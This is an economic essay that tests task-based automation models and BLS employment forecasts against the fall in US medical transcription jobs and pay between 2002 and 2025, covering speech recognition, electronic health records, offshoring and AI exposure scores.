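Medical transcription lost 58% of its jobs between 2002 and 2025, and its median wage fell behind both prices and other workers' pay. Most economic models that predict when a technology will cut jobs and when it will cut pay are task-based. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Transcription is a hard test for these models because jobs and pay fell together and much of the work went to doctors.

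### Is typing from dictation routine?

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping and calculation are routine, but driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are not, because people can do them without being able to state the rules they follow.

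Their model has one production function:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Output Q depends on routine and nonroutine work. People do L_R of the routine work and computers do C, while only people do the nonroutine work, L_N. The weight of nonroutine work in production is β, a number between 0 and 1. Computers substitute perfectly for people in routine work, so nobody will pay a person more for it than a computer costs, and the routine wage therefore equals the price of computing.

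When computing gets cheaper, firms use more routine input, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable. If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, firms use four times as much routine input per hour of nonroutine work. The routine wage halves and the nonroutine wage doubles. Workers move into nonroutine tasks, and computers supply all the extra routine input.

The American economy broadly followed this pattern. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by how much of each kind of work they involved, on a 100-point scale based on the jobs of 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job fell 8.7 points for routine office work and rose 11.5 points for managing and communicating.

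If typing is routine and correcting a draft is not, the model predicts that back-end speech recognition will reduce hours of typing, increase hours of correcting, and raise the pay for correcting relative to typing. Hours changed as predicted, but the relative pay for correcting fell. At typical 2018 rates, an editor earned $8 to $9.60 an hour, against $12 for a typist.

The model may still hold for wages across the whole economy, where a worker displaced from typing gains by moving to nonroutine work elsewhere. By 2025 a transcriptionist who moved to medical records work could expect a 27% raise at the median, which supports this reading. It does not explain why the people who stayed to do the less routine half of their old job earned less for it.

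The larger difficulty is that transcription was not routine by the 2003 definition. Using the rest of the report to work out a mumbled drug name is much more like reading a scrawled cheque than adding a column of figures. The paper notes that speech software of the time could recognise words and short phrases but handled only rudimentary conversation. A reader in 2003 could reasonably have concluded that transcriptionists' jobs were fairly safe from automation, although hospitals were already buying drafts produced by software.

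Software produced usable drafts by estimating the rules from thousands of corrected reports, without anybody writing them down. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, describing the need for explicit instructions as a constraint "at present" and mentioning that pattern-recognising software was under development. But if a task counts as routine once a machine can do it, the routine category is more useful for explaining past automation than for predicting the next case.

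Their side remark that a machine can replace a worker without doing everything she does has held up better. Cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Hospitals likewise replaced transcriptionists with front-end speech recognition, even though it could not phone the doctor about an implausible dose.

### A wage bill that fell by two-thirds

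Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, predict what happens to an industry's wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour. They start from an identity:

Wage bill = value added × labour share

Tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, and machines do all those up to a point I. The share of value added that goes to labour is

s = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((A_L/W) × (R/A_K))^(1−σ)]

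Γ measures how much of the work people do. W is the wage, and R is the cost of capital. A_L and A_K are the productivity of labour and capital, and σ measures how easily one task can be substituted for another. If σ equals 1, the terms for wages and productivity drop out and the labour share is N − I.

Automation raises I, which always lowers labour's share (the displacement effect). It also makes output cheaper, which raises value added and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks for people raise N, which raises labour's share (the reinstatement effect). The wage bill falls if the displacement effect outweighs the other two.

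Line rates give a rough picture of displacement. According to For The Record (2018), most contracts once paid transcription companies 16 cents a line or more, and many workers on production pay got 10 or 11 cents of that, so labour's share of the price was 63% to 69%. Companies later halved workers' pay for edited lines to about 5 cents, while hospitals, according to Acusis's managers, paid 10 to 12 cents. Labour's share was then 42% to 55%. The prices come from different companies and dates, but labour's share clearly fell. With pay per line halved, the number of lines would have had to double to keep the wage bill level, but doctors were dictating less.

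Based on official figures, American transcriptionists would have earned about $4.8 billion in 2002 and $1.7 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars, if everyone had worked full-time at the median wage. Measured in logarithms, so that the contributions of jobs and pay add up, 83% of this 65% fall came from fewer jobs and 17% from lower real pay.

The model fits a falling wage bill but does not predict how the fall divides between jobs and wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo say this depends on how labour supply responds to pay and on imperfections in the labour market, and they leave both out. The model therefore does not help explain why pay fell as well as jobs.

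The model is more useful for identifying which technologies harm workers. The productivity effect is proportional to the money saved by replacing a worker, so a technology that is only slightly cheaper than a low-paid worker displaces her and creates little demand elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. Front-end speech recognition seems to be a clear case, since two and a half extra minutes of a senior doctor's time cancelled what a hospital saved on a typed discharge summary. The displacement was complete, but the real productivity gain was small and may have been negative.

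Human scribes are the obvious candidate for reinstatement. The industry's weakly sourced estimate is that there were about 50,000 full-time-equivalent scribes in 2020. Adding the transcriptionists counted that year gives about the 2002 total. The true combined figure was smaller, because the official count of transcriptionists already includes some scribes. Scribes also earned less than transcriptionists, and few of them had been transcriptionists.

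The model concerns industries and whole economies, so it allows an occupation to vanish while its industry hires more people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.70% a year between 1987 and 2017, while reinstatement added back 0.35%. In the previous four decades the two had almost cancelled out, at 0.48% and 0.47%. Displacement exceeded reinstatement by much less across the economy than it did within transcription.

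### When cheaper notes create jobs

Better tools do not always reduce employment in the industry that adopts them. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, points out that output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century. People bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers.

His model has three equations. Output is q = A × L, where L is labour and A is output per worker. With competition, the price is p = w/A, where w is the wage. Customers buy D(p) at that price, so the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. If ε is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and wages stay the same, then a 1% rise in A changes employment by

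(ε − 1)%

Higher productivity therefore raises employment if ε is above 1 and lowers it if ε is below 1. Bessen argues that ε tends to fall as a product gets cheaper, because customers have already met their most pressing needs. He made the same argument in *Automation and Jobs* (2017), using two centuries of data on textiles, steel and cars. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

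If ε is constant, employment changes in proportion to A^(ε−1). The table applies this formula to three estimates of how much software drafts raised an editor's output. Managers reported the 25% and 40% gains. The threefold gain is the most that technology companies advertised, according to AHDI's *Technological Impact on Compensation* (2015).

| Output per hour | Jobs left if ε = 0 | If ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 2 |
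|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 80% | 89% | 100% | 125% |
| 1.4 times | 71% | 85% | 100% | 140% |
| 3 times | 33% | 58% | 100% | 300% |

Demand for medical notes is probably inelastic, since each visit needs one note whatever transcription costs. But even if the elasticity ε is zero, output per hour would have to rise 2.4 times for only 42% of the jobs to remain. A gain of 25–40% would leave 71–80% of them. Productivity gains and saturated demand can explain some of the job losses, but less than half.

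Much of the rest came from a change in the substitutes available to hospitals. Bessen says in a footnote that his model requires either that the product has no close substitute or that the substitute's price changes little. Neither condition held here. Once a hospital had an EHR, its doctors could type notes at almost no cost to its budget. Hospitals bought fewer transcribed lines even as the price per line fell, which implies that the demand curve itself had moved.

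Bessen could fairly reply that the case falls outside his conditions and so does not count against him. Still, knowing how hospitals had responded to past changes in the price of typing would have been of little use, because having doctors type their own notes had not been an option before.

### Which tasks were the expert ones?

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) treats pay and jobs separately, unlike the earlier models. It ranks tasks by how much expertise they require and assumes that a worker can do any task at or below her own level. An occupation combines simple and harder tasks. Its workers must do every task that machines have not taken over, so only those who can do the hardest of these tasks can enter.

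Formally, an occupation's hardest task requires expertise φ, and machines do every task that requires some expertise, up to level I. Machines cannot do some simple physical and social tasks that require no expertise. While I is below φ, only people with expertise of at least φ can do the job. As I rises towards φ, machines take over the easier expert tasks, the same few people produce more, and their wage rises. When I reaches φ, machines do all the expert tasks and anybody can do what is left, so the wage drops to that of unskilled work and employment jumps.

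Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that removing a job's complex tasks lets more people do it, and that the newcomers push pay down. Their 2025 paper gives an example of this and one of the reverse, both from 1980 to 2018. Stock clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as calculating prices, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million while their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping of accounting clerks, whose number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million while their hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

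The table follows lecture slides from MIT (2026) for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

| Tasks automated | Average expertise | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpert ones | Up | Flat or down | Up |
| Expert ones | Down | Up | Flat or down |

Transcription matches neither row, because jobs and relative pay both fell. The model does not exclude this, though, because Autor and Thompson also estimate a separate effect of the number of tasks. An occupation that loses tasks loses jobs and pay, whatever the level of those tasks. Across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, and leaving out a constant for each broad group of occupations, they estimate:

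Change in log pay = 0.175 × E + 0.334 × T

Change in log jobs = −0.510 × E + 1.430 × T

E is the change in expertise in standard deviations, T is the proportional change in the number of tasks, and all changes are measured per decade. If an occupation loses 10% of its tasks and its expertise stays the same, its jobs fall by about 13% and its pay by about 3%, compared with similar occupations.

Between 2010 and 2025, the median transcriptionist's pay fell from 97% to 79% of the all-occupation median, and payroll jobs fell from about 80,000 to 41,550. Per decade, that is a log change of −0.14 in relative pay and −0.44 in jobs. Solving the two equations with these figures gives a loss of 35% of tasks and 0.12 standard deviations of expertise per decade. Because the expertise loss is small, the quantity effect would explain nearly all of the decline.

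That result is weaker than it looks for three reasons. The model has two equations and two unknowns, so any combination of pay and jobs would have "fitted". The solution also extrapolates far beyond the changes in task numbers that Autor and Thompson plot, which run only from about −8% to +8% a decade. Most importantly, T counts kinds of tasks, not hours of work. The official description of the job still lists taking dictation and transcribing it, and editors still did both on difficult recordings, but the volume of transcription fell as doctors stopped sending their notes.

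Autor and Thompson's sample also leaves out the occupations most like medical transcription. To test the effect of automating routine work, they used a language model to sort task descriptions into routine and other tasks. It classed every typist task as routine, which left no tasks whose expertise they could measure, so they dropped typists from that test. In other tests they set aside telephone operators and three groups of machine operators, whose employment had collapsed. They acknowledge that these four run counter to their model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines cannot do. Hospital secretaries who transcribed had such tasks, including answering the phone, but home-based typists had hardly any.

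The defence of Autor and Thompson's model is that its estimates are averages. In their pay regression, changes in expertise explain 4% of the variation left over after the other factors, and changes in task numbers explain 2%, so the model should not be expected to get each occupation right. In a footnote to their explanation of falling employment, they also concede that saturated demand is a plausible alternative, which their model rules out by assuming that demand is elastic.

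### Does editing need more expertise than typing?

The model can explain the lower pay but not the lost jobs if editing needs less expertise than typing, and the lost jobs but not the lower pay if editing needs more. Whether editing needs more or less depends on which part of the old job required expertise.

A typist worked out what the doctor had said, which took medical knowledge, and typed it quickly, which took manual skill. Software took over most of the typing and, when its transcript was correct, the interpretation too. But the editor still had to catch errors, such as Lasix for lithium, which took the same medical knowledge. In the model, the hardest remaining task determines how much expertise a job needs, so editing should need as much as typing, and might need more on average. Proofreading, the closest occupation that Autor and Thompson discuss, came to require more expertise between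 1977 and 2018 because it lost simple tasks such as laying the proof and the copy side by side.

Home-based transcriptionists made a similar argument in a petition, *Stop the hidden exploitation of home-based Medical Transcriptionists in MT Services (MTSO)*, which states that speech recognition "did not replace the need for the same level of skilled workers". The transcriptionists had an obvious interest in saying so, but Garcia, David and Chand's interviews support them on the range of skills involved.

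The main argument that editing requires less expertise than typing is that it narrowed the gap between fast and slow typists, as in Weishar's Wisconsin clinics. A draft also supplies the spelling of most drug names, which a beginner would otherwise have to look up.

The model implies that less-trained people should have come in if the barrier had fallen. In a 2007 interview in For The Record, one industry figure said that the biggest shortage was of speech recognition editors. Another recalled that a 2002 survey by the professional association had found an average age of about 50, and guessed that it had since reached 55. The second number is only a guess, but it points away from an influx of beginners, because a workforce that ages five years in five years is taking in almost nobody new.

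The knowledge needed was therefore probably about the same, but speed became less valuable. Employers who paid by the line rewarded speed directly, and rewarded judgement only if they added a bonus for quality, which many did not. So an editor could need as much expertise as before and still earn less. Neither the word "expert" nor the task description shows this, because Autor and Thompson measure a task's expertise by how rare the words in its description are.

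### Four ways to lose 58% of the jobs

The number of transcription jobs is the product of four quantities, divided by the hours in a working year:

Jobs = notes written × share sent to transcription × share done onshore × hours per note ÷ hours per job

This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever caused the decline. The table shows what we can and can't learn from the identity. Its figures are illustrative, except for 19.2 minutes, which is roughly the time it takes to type a 47-line summary at the usual speed. A job is 2,000 hours of work a year. The 2002 row is set to give about the right number of jobs, and each row below it gives about 42% of that number.

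| Illustrative case | Notes a year | Sent to transcription | Done onshore | Minutes per note | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.3 billion | 50% | 95% | 19.2 | 98,800 |
| Doctors write most notes themselves | 1.7 billion | 20% | 95% | 15.5 | 41,700 |
| Software halves the time per note | 1.7 billion | 32% | 95% | 9.6 | 41,300 |
| Much of the work goes abroad | 1.7 billion | 30% | 65% | 15 | 41,400 |
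| The number of notes stays flat | 1.3 billion | 30% | 85% | 15 | 41,400 |

The employment total alone is not enough to choose between these rows. Under the first, the decline of transcription would be due mainly to EHRs, under the second to artificial intelligence and under the third to trade.

Halving the time per note would require output per hour to double, far above the 25–40% gains that managers reported. If editors did 85% of the volume with those gains and typists did the rest at the old speed, the average time per note fell to 76–83% of its old level. That drop is between a fifth and a third of the total decline, measured in logarithms.

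Estimates of the share of work sent abroad in 2008 range from 14% to 40%. If that share started at 5% and the number of notes rose by 30%, the share of notes sent to transcription must have fallen by between 33% and 57%. In the lower half of that range, offshoring caused about as much of the job loss as doctors typing their own notes. In the upper half, doctors' typing was clearly the largest single cause. The upper half is more plausible because hospitals' steepest job losses came as they adopted EHRs.

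The starting total is also uncertain. If 10,000 to 22,000 of the people counted in 2025 were typists and editors and the rest were scribes, the ratio to explain is 0.10 to 0.22 instead of 0.42. Software drafts would then account for 8% to 19% of the decline.

Even perfect figures for all four quantities would not settle what caused the decline, because the quantities affect one another. Software drafts made each line cheaper to transcribe, so hospitals had a reason to keep sending notes out. Without the drafts, hospitals might have closed their transcription departments sooner. If so, the software saved some jobs even as it cut the hours spent on each note. Software and offshore typing were also linked, because Indian companies could correct drafts more cheaply than they could type notes.

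### Four explanations of lower pay

Task loss, weak demand, offshore competition and employers' power over line rates could each have lowered pay. Their effects are hard to separate in the national average, but pay in hospitals and transcription companies moved so differently that comparing the two helps.

| 2002 to 2018 | Jobs | Real average pay |
|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | −71% | +4% |
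| Business support services, including transcription companies | +39% | −16% |

If weak demand had directly lowered everyone's pay, hospital pay should have fallen too. The quantity effect has the same problem, because it applies to the whole occupation, not just one kind of employer. Hospital averages somewhat overstate how well pay held up, since shrinking departments tend to keep their longest-serving and best-paid staff. That could hide a modest fall, but hardly one as large as the contractors'.

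Weak demand could have lowered pay indirectly. Hospitals and doctors' offices cut about 49,000 transcription jobs between 2002 and 2018, about three times as many as business support firms had in 2018. Some of those people retired or left the occupation, but many looked for the same work elsewhere, which fits the crowds of applicants that Kivi described in 2018. More applicants would let business support firms hire more people at lower pay. Autor and Thompson attribute that pattern to lost expertise, but more applicants could produce it without any change in expertise. Some of the growth at these firms was probably in scribes, who would also lower average pay.

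Offshore competition set a limit on what an American company would pay. An Indian company typed and checked a line for 4 to 5 cents, and American editors ended up earning the same rate. The match suggests that offshore prices influenced editors' pay, but halving a rate of 8 or 10 cents gives the same result. American companies still paid about 8 cents for a typed line in 2018, long after Indian companies had offered to do the work for half that. Offshore competition did not force the typing rate down, though it may have helped keep it from rising. An unchanged 8-cent rate lost 28% of its value to inflation from 2002 to 2018.

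The employers' power over rates is the hardest to measure. Employers can pay workers less than their work brings in when those workers have few other places to go. Many transcriptionists were in that position because they needed to work from home and the nearest alternatives mostly paid less. They also depended on rules their employer wrote. In the 2012 lawsuit over unpaid time, reported in For The Record, transcriptionists alleged that Transcend had also underpaid their overtime.

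The evidence on who kept the money fits this explanation poorly. By the prices given above, companies cut pay by 5 to 5.5 cents a line and the price to hospitals fell by 4 to 6 cents, so nearly all of the cut seems to have gone to the hospitals, not to the companies' profits. The largest company went bankrupt in 2014. The companies might still have had power over their workers while hospitals had power over the companies. A firm with no power over its editors would have lost them when it cut their hourly earnings by a third.

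Paying by output made the cuts easier. Susan Whatley, who ran a transcription course in Florida, told For The Record in 2015 that the biggest influence on pay was the switch from hourly wages to pure production pay. She started at a hospital around 1999 on about $10 an hour, with an incentive for extra lines, overtime, health insurance and a pension. By 2015 a typist who did 1,000 lines a day at 8 cents a line earned $20,000 a year, which is still about $10 an hour. Official wage figures exclude insurance and pensions, so they understate the loss for anyone who moved from a job like hers to a contractor that offered neither.

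Pay also still varied by location, although the work could be done from any home with an internet connection. In May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it averaged $22.51 an hour in Rapid City, South Dakota, and $13.82 in San Antonio, Texas. A year earlier, the average at general hospitals nationwide was $21.53. A single national market for typing would not leave a 39% gap between two cities. Either the job title covered different work in each, with more scribes in San Antonio, or pay depended more on the type of employer than on the work.

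The most likely account combines these four explanations. EHRs and doctors' own typing reduced the demand for transcription, and hospitals responded by cutting jobs rather than wages. The people they let go competed for work at companies that paid by the line, and offshore prices limited what those companies could offer. Employers' power probably determined how fast the rates fell. No data here are good enough to reliably estimate how much each factor contributed.

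### Work that leaves the wage bill

Models of automation mostly divide tasks between labour and capital. In transcription, a large part of the work went from one kind of worker to another, who did it without extra pay. Because the time these workers spend on it doesn't add to the wage bill, measured productivity rises even if the total time people spend on notes goes up.

Autor and Thompson come closest to allowing for typing to move to doctors. In their model an expert can always do less expert work, and they note that most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Medical notes also depend on what only the doctor knows, such as what she felt when she examined the patient, but for decades doctors dictated their notes and someone else typed them. The model takes the bundle of tasks in each job as given, so it cannot explain why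 hospitals made typing part of the doctor's job again. It does imply that adding a simple task to an expert job should lower its pay, but the effect of a few minutes of typing would be very hard to detect among everything else that determines doctors' income.

None of the models tracks the quality of the note. Software drafts had far more errors than the corrected reports, but both count as one note in the formulas. Bessen does mention that technology can raise demand by making a product better or faster to deliver, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies include ones that replace people with a worse service. The price could reflect quality if customers refused to pay for bad notes, but only if they could see the errors. A hospital administrator sees the price per line and the turnaround time, while the patient bears the risk of a wrong dose.

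Checking a machine's draft fits awkwardly into this framework. Software created the task, so in Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms it reinstates labour and should raise the demand for it. For a decade or so it did provide work for transcriptionists, at half the rate per line. Hospitals then gave the checking to doctors, along with the dictation and the typing. The model counts this as labour whoever does it, but a task's value in the model is what an employer pays for it, and hospitals rarely paid doctors separately for checking. The hospital records one note at the same cost whether a doctor signs the draft unread or spends five minutes correcting it.

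## How past forecasts fared

In 2007 BLS projected that the number of medical transcriptionists would grow by 14% between 2006 and 2016, but it fell by 41%. BLS discussed both offshore typing and speech recognition. Its main mistake was to assume that more medical care would mean more work for transcriptionists.

The table compares six ten-year projections for medical transcriptionists by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) with what happened. Both use the agency's wider job count, which includes the self-employed. The 2006–16, 2010–20 and 2025–35 figures are from BLS handbooks. The others are from copies of BLS figures in a reprint of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook, 2010-11 Edition*, CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists* for 2016–26, and Singulariki, a website of occupational data, for 2024–34.

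| Period | Jobs at the start | BLS projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 98,000 | 112,000 (+14%) | 57,400 (−41%) |
| 2008–18 | 105,200 | about 116,800 (+11%) | about 57,000 (−46%) |
| 2010–20 | 95,100 | 100,700 (+6%) | about 52,000 (−45%) |
| 2016–26 | 57,400 | 55,400 (−3%) | 42,000 by 2025 (−27%) |
| 2024–34 | 43,900 | 41,800 (−4.9%) | 42,000 by 2025 (−4%) |
| 2025–35 | 42,000 | 40,200 (−4%) | – |

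The outcomes for 2018 and 2020 are estimates from the payroll counts, assuming that 5% of transcriptionists were self-employed, as in 2016. The 2020 payroll count was unusually low, and using 2021 instead gives a fall of 38%.

In all three projections of growth, the projected number of jobs was about twice the actual number ten years later. BLS later projected small declines, such as 3% by 2028, according to the careers website Firsthand, and 7% from 2021 to 2031, according to Truity's *Medical Transcriptionist*. BLS expected the occupation to lose 2,100 jobs between 2024 and 2034, and 1,900 of them had gone by 2025, though a one-year change in these figures could easily be noise.

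The recession of 2007–2009 explains only a little of the 2006–16 error. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for that decade, the average occupation grew 3.6% instead of the projected 10.4%, a gap of about 7 points, compared with 55 points for transcriptionists. BLS also stopped counting second jobs in 2008 and unpaid family workers in 2014, but these changes can hardly account for 40,000 lost jobs. If many of the people in the later counts were scribes, the projections were even further off.

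### "All of which will require transcription"

In 2001 Shniper, a BLS economist, predicted rapid growth through 2008. She argued that an ageing population would need more tests and treatments, each of which would have to be documented, and that people would still have to correct what speech software produced. EdInformatics reprints much the same reasoning for the projection to 2014.

BLS repeated the forecast in its 2008–09 handbook and added that overseas transcription would only supplement American work, partly because Americans would have to edit the reports that came back. It also expected electronic health records to sustain demand, since doctors, insurers and regulators would want documents they could share easily. Instead, these records gave hospitals a way to pass the typing to doctors.

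BLS correctly predicted that people would still have to correct the drafts. But it assumed that transcriptionists would do this work, and it made little allowance for each of them becoming more productive.

In March 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut projected growth to 6%. It accurately described back-end speech recognition as making "the individual transcriptionist far more productive", but it still expected a growing number of tests and procedures, "all of which will require transcription". More care does mean more notes, but doctors can write the notes themselves. The bureau's outlook mentioned neither doctors' own typing nor EHRs, although the 2009 stimulus law had offered doctors payments for adopting EHRs.

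BLS's forecast of 6% job growth was also hard to reconcile with the software's effect on output. If each editor produced 25–40% more, as managers reported, the volume of transcription would have had to rise by 32–48% in ten years for jobs to grow that much. BLS may have thought that much of the gain had already happened by 2010, when the largest transcription company ran most of its work through software.

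By the 2016–26 edition, which CareerPlanner reprints, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had recognized that speech recognition and EHRs often let doctors create some of the documentation "in the moment". The next paragraph contradicted this by repeating that all the additional tests and procedures would require transcription. In the current edition, from October 2026, BLS no longer mentions growing health care. It gives two reasons for decline, doctors documenting visits in real time and transcriptionists producing more, yet it projects a fall of only 4%.

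These errors affected people's choices. Counsellors, students and job seekers use the handbook widely, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2008–09 Editions of the Occupational Outlook Handbook* (2007), and BLS predicted in that edition that transcriptionists would have good job opportunities. Someone who trained in 2008 because of that forecast joined an occupation that lost 38% of its payroll jobs over the next ten years.

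### How BLS makes a projection

BLS first projects employment in each industry, then estimates how the mix of occupations within it will change. In 2007 it expected health services to grow by 21.7% over the decade. If the number of transcriptionists grew by 14%, their share of health workers would fall by about 6%. Their actual number fell so much that, if health services had grown as projected, their share would have dropped by about half. This comparison is rough because some transcriptionists worked for companies outside health services, but it shows that the large error was in the occupation's share.

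The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) changes these shares cautiously. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance about as fast as they have in the past, and it generally adjusts for a new technology only where the evidence is convincing.

Extending the payroll trend would have predicted transcription jobs more accurately than the BLS projection did. Payroll jobs fell by 2.3% a year between 2002 and 2008. At that rate, the 95,100 jobs of 2010 would have fallen to about 75,000 by 2020, halving the projection's error. BLS may not have used this trend because its wider count showed no steady decline, rising from 98,000 in 2006 to 105,200 in 2008 before falling to 95,100 in 2010.

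Most Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections do better than this one. BLS correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78% of the time for 2006–16, and it reports the same figure for 2008–18. It was much worse at projecting which occupations would grow faster than the whole economy, getting 57% right in the first period and 52% in the second.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also compares its results with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. BLS's summed errors for detailed occupations were smaller than the naive model's in all four evaluations, including those for 2012–22 and 2014–24, but only by 4–8%. For transcriptionists, the naive model would have been more accurate than BLS's projection. If total employment grows 10%, as BLS projected in 2007, the naive model gives about 108,000 jobs in 2016, which is still nearly double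 the actual number.

The later transcription projections fit a wider pattern. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. That factor can't be used to correct the projection for a single occupation. Data scientist jobs, for example, grew 553% when BLS had projected 23%.

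### Film, trucks and AI

BLS sometimes projects a decline before it appears in the employment figures. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes one such case, photographic process workers, when digital cameras were replacing film. BLS projected that their employment would fall 23.6% from 2004 to 2014. It fell 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS correctly expected digital cameras to reduce employment but projected only about a third of the loss.

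The same article describes a case where caution proved right. In the 2010s many people thought self-driving vehicles would replace truck drivers, but BLS judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay any effect. The number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. A forecaster who relied only on the transcription case would have projected too few drivers.

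The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now partly accounts for AI in its projections. According to its *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, staff used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, then adjusted some of the projections. In August 2026, BLS projected in *Employment Projections* (2026) that office and administrative support would lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, by 2035, partly because of AI. BLS acknowledges that technology could now advance faster than in the past, and Machovec and colleagues write that its methods are not designed to capture extremely rapid change.

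In the same projections, word processors and typists lose 34% of their jobs by 2035, according to TechInformed. BLS attributes this to other workers taking over the typing and to machine learning, which are also the main reasons transcription declined. The projected loss for transcriptionists is only 4%, most likely because they work in health care, which BLS expects to keep growing. If the wider count of transcriptionists kept falling as fast as it did from 2016 to 2025, about 30,000 jobs would be left in 2035, not the projected 40,200.

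### What other forecasters expected

Sellers of speech recognition mainly made claims about accuracy and output. Some advertised 97–99% accuracy or a threefold rise in output, but hospitals got much less.

The boldest forecast came from an industry figure who told For The Record in 2007 that speech recognition would double output and halve the number of transcriptionists needed. Payroll jobs did fall by 52% between 2007 and 2025, but not for the predicted reason; output per editor never came close to doubling.

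Others expected little change. Info-Tech (2008), a research firm, wrote that speech software had made no significant inroads and that demand for human transcriptionists was growing rapidly. Its evidence for the growth was the BLS projection of 14%. Medical Transcription Exposed's *Medical Transcription and Voice Recognition* (2008), a blog post, cited the same figure, so neither source offered an independent forecast of growth.

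The blog post is still the more interesting forecast because it describes how the decline would happen. It argues that transcriptionists would be needed until speech recognition had improved far beyond its level at the time and the vast majority of doctors had adopted it, neither of which would happen "very soon". The steepest job losses began about three years later. Doctors did start dictating straight into the record, but hospitals did not wait for the predicted improvement in the software, which was still making many errors.

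In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known forecast of automation. According to *The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 of about 700 American occupations as automatable or not, with the help of machine learning experts. They trained a statistical model on those labels to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated, based on its description in O*NET. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%. The website AI Job Watch gives their figure for medical transcriptionists as 89%.

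Later studies estimated much lower totals. One put only 9% of American workers at high risk, because it accounted for the different tasks people do within the same occupation. Stephany and Lorenz ran their own survey of Austrian experts and concluded that most of the gap comes from the choice of model. A model trained on yes-or-no labels classifies far more jobs as high-risk than one trained on degrees of risk.

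The 89% estimate for transcription looks good in hindsight, but it was only the chance that computers could take over the job. It didn't cover how many jobs would go, or when, beyond a span of about 20 years. One outcome also can't show whether 89% was a better estimate than 60%. Nearly a quarter of payroll transcription jobs had already gone by May 2011, and the high-risk group included almost half of all American jobs, so transcription's place in it revealed little about that job in particular.

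| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, 2006–16 and 2010–20 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Saw software and offshoring, missed doctors' typing |
| BLS, 2016–26 | Right | Far too small | Too slow | Right |
| Industry figure, 2007 | Right | About right | No date | Mostly wrong |
| Medical Transcription Exposed, 2008 | Right | Not given | Too late | Partly right |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Right | Not given | Within about 20 years | Not given |

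No forecaster in the table got all four right. BLS identified the route only after most of the loss had happened, and knowing it did not improve its estimate of the size of the loss.

### Exposure scores

Most recent forecasts of AI's effect on work begin with an exposure score, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Transcriptionists score very high. *The AI Exposure Landscape* (2026), a personal website that rates 342 occupations from 0 to 10, gives them a 10, compared with an average of 4.7 for American workers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, scores medical secretaries, the nearest match in its classification. It puts their share of exposed tasks at 53%, higher than in 91% of occupations, according to Singulariki. The score was 8 points higher in 2023. AI did not get worse over the next two years,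 so the drop must come from the way the ILO scored the tasks.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own ranking of occupations by AI exposure, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combined five existing measures, three that estimate what AI could do in theory and two that use records of what people ask the AI models Claude and Copilot to do. BLS converted each measure into a percentile rank, took the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the usage ranks, and sorted 831 occupations into four groups. About a quarter of them, 206, are in the "very high" group.

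BLS warns that exposure is not a forecast of job losses, pay or adoption. It also notes that the measures treat an occupation's tasks as independent of one another and don't separate automation from assistance. The theoretical measures describe AI as of mid-2023 at the latest, and by then general hospitals had already cut 87% of their transcription jobs. A high score today therefore can't count as a successful prediction, because most of the occupation's decline had already happened.

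OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt" and adds two other factors: whether the work needs a human, and how much demand grows when the price falls. OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in less alarming forecasts, but the additions are sensible. The demand factor would have given a useful warning, since demand for transcription hardly grew as it got cheaper. The human factor would have wrongly suggested that transcriptionists' jobs were safe, because someone did have to check the notes, but hospitals gave that work to doctors.

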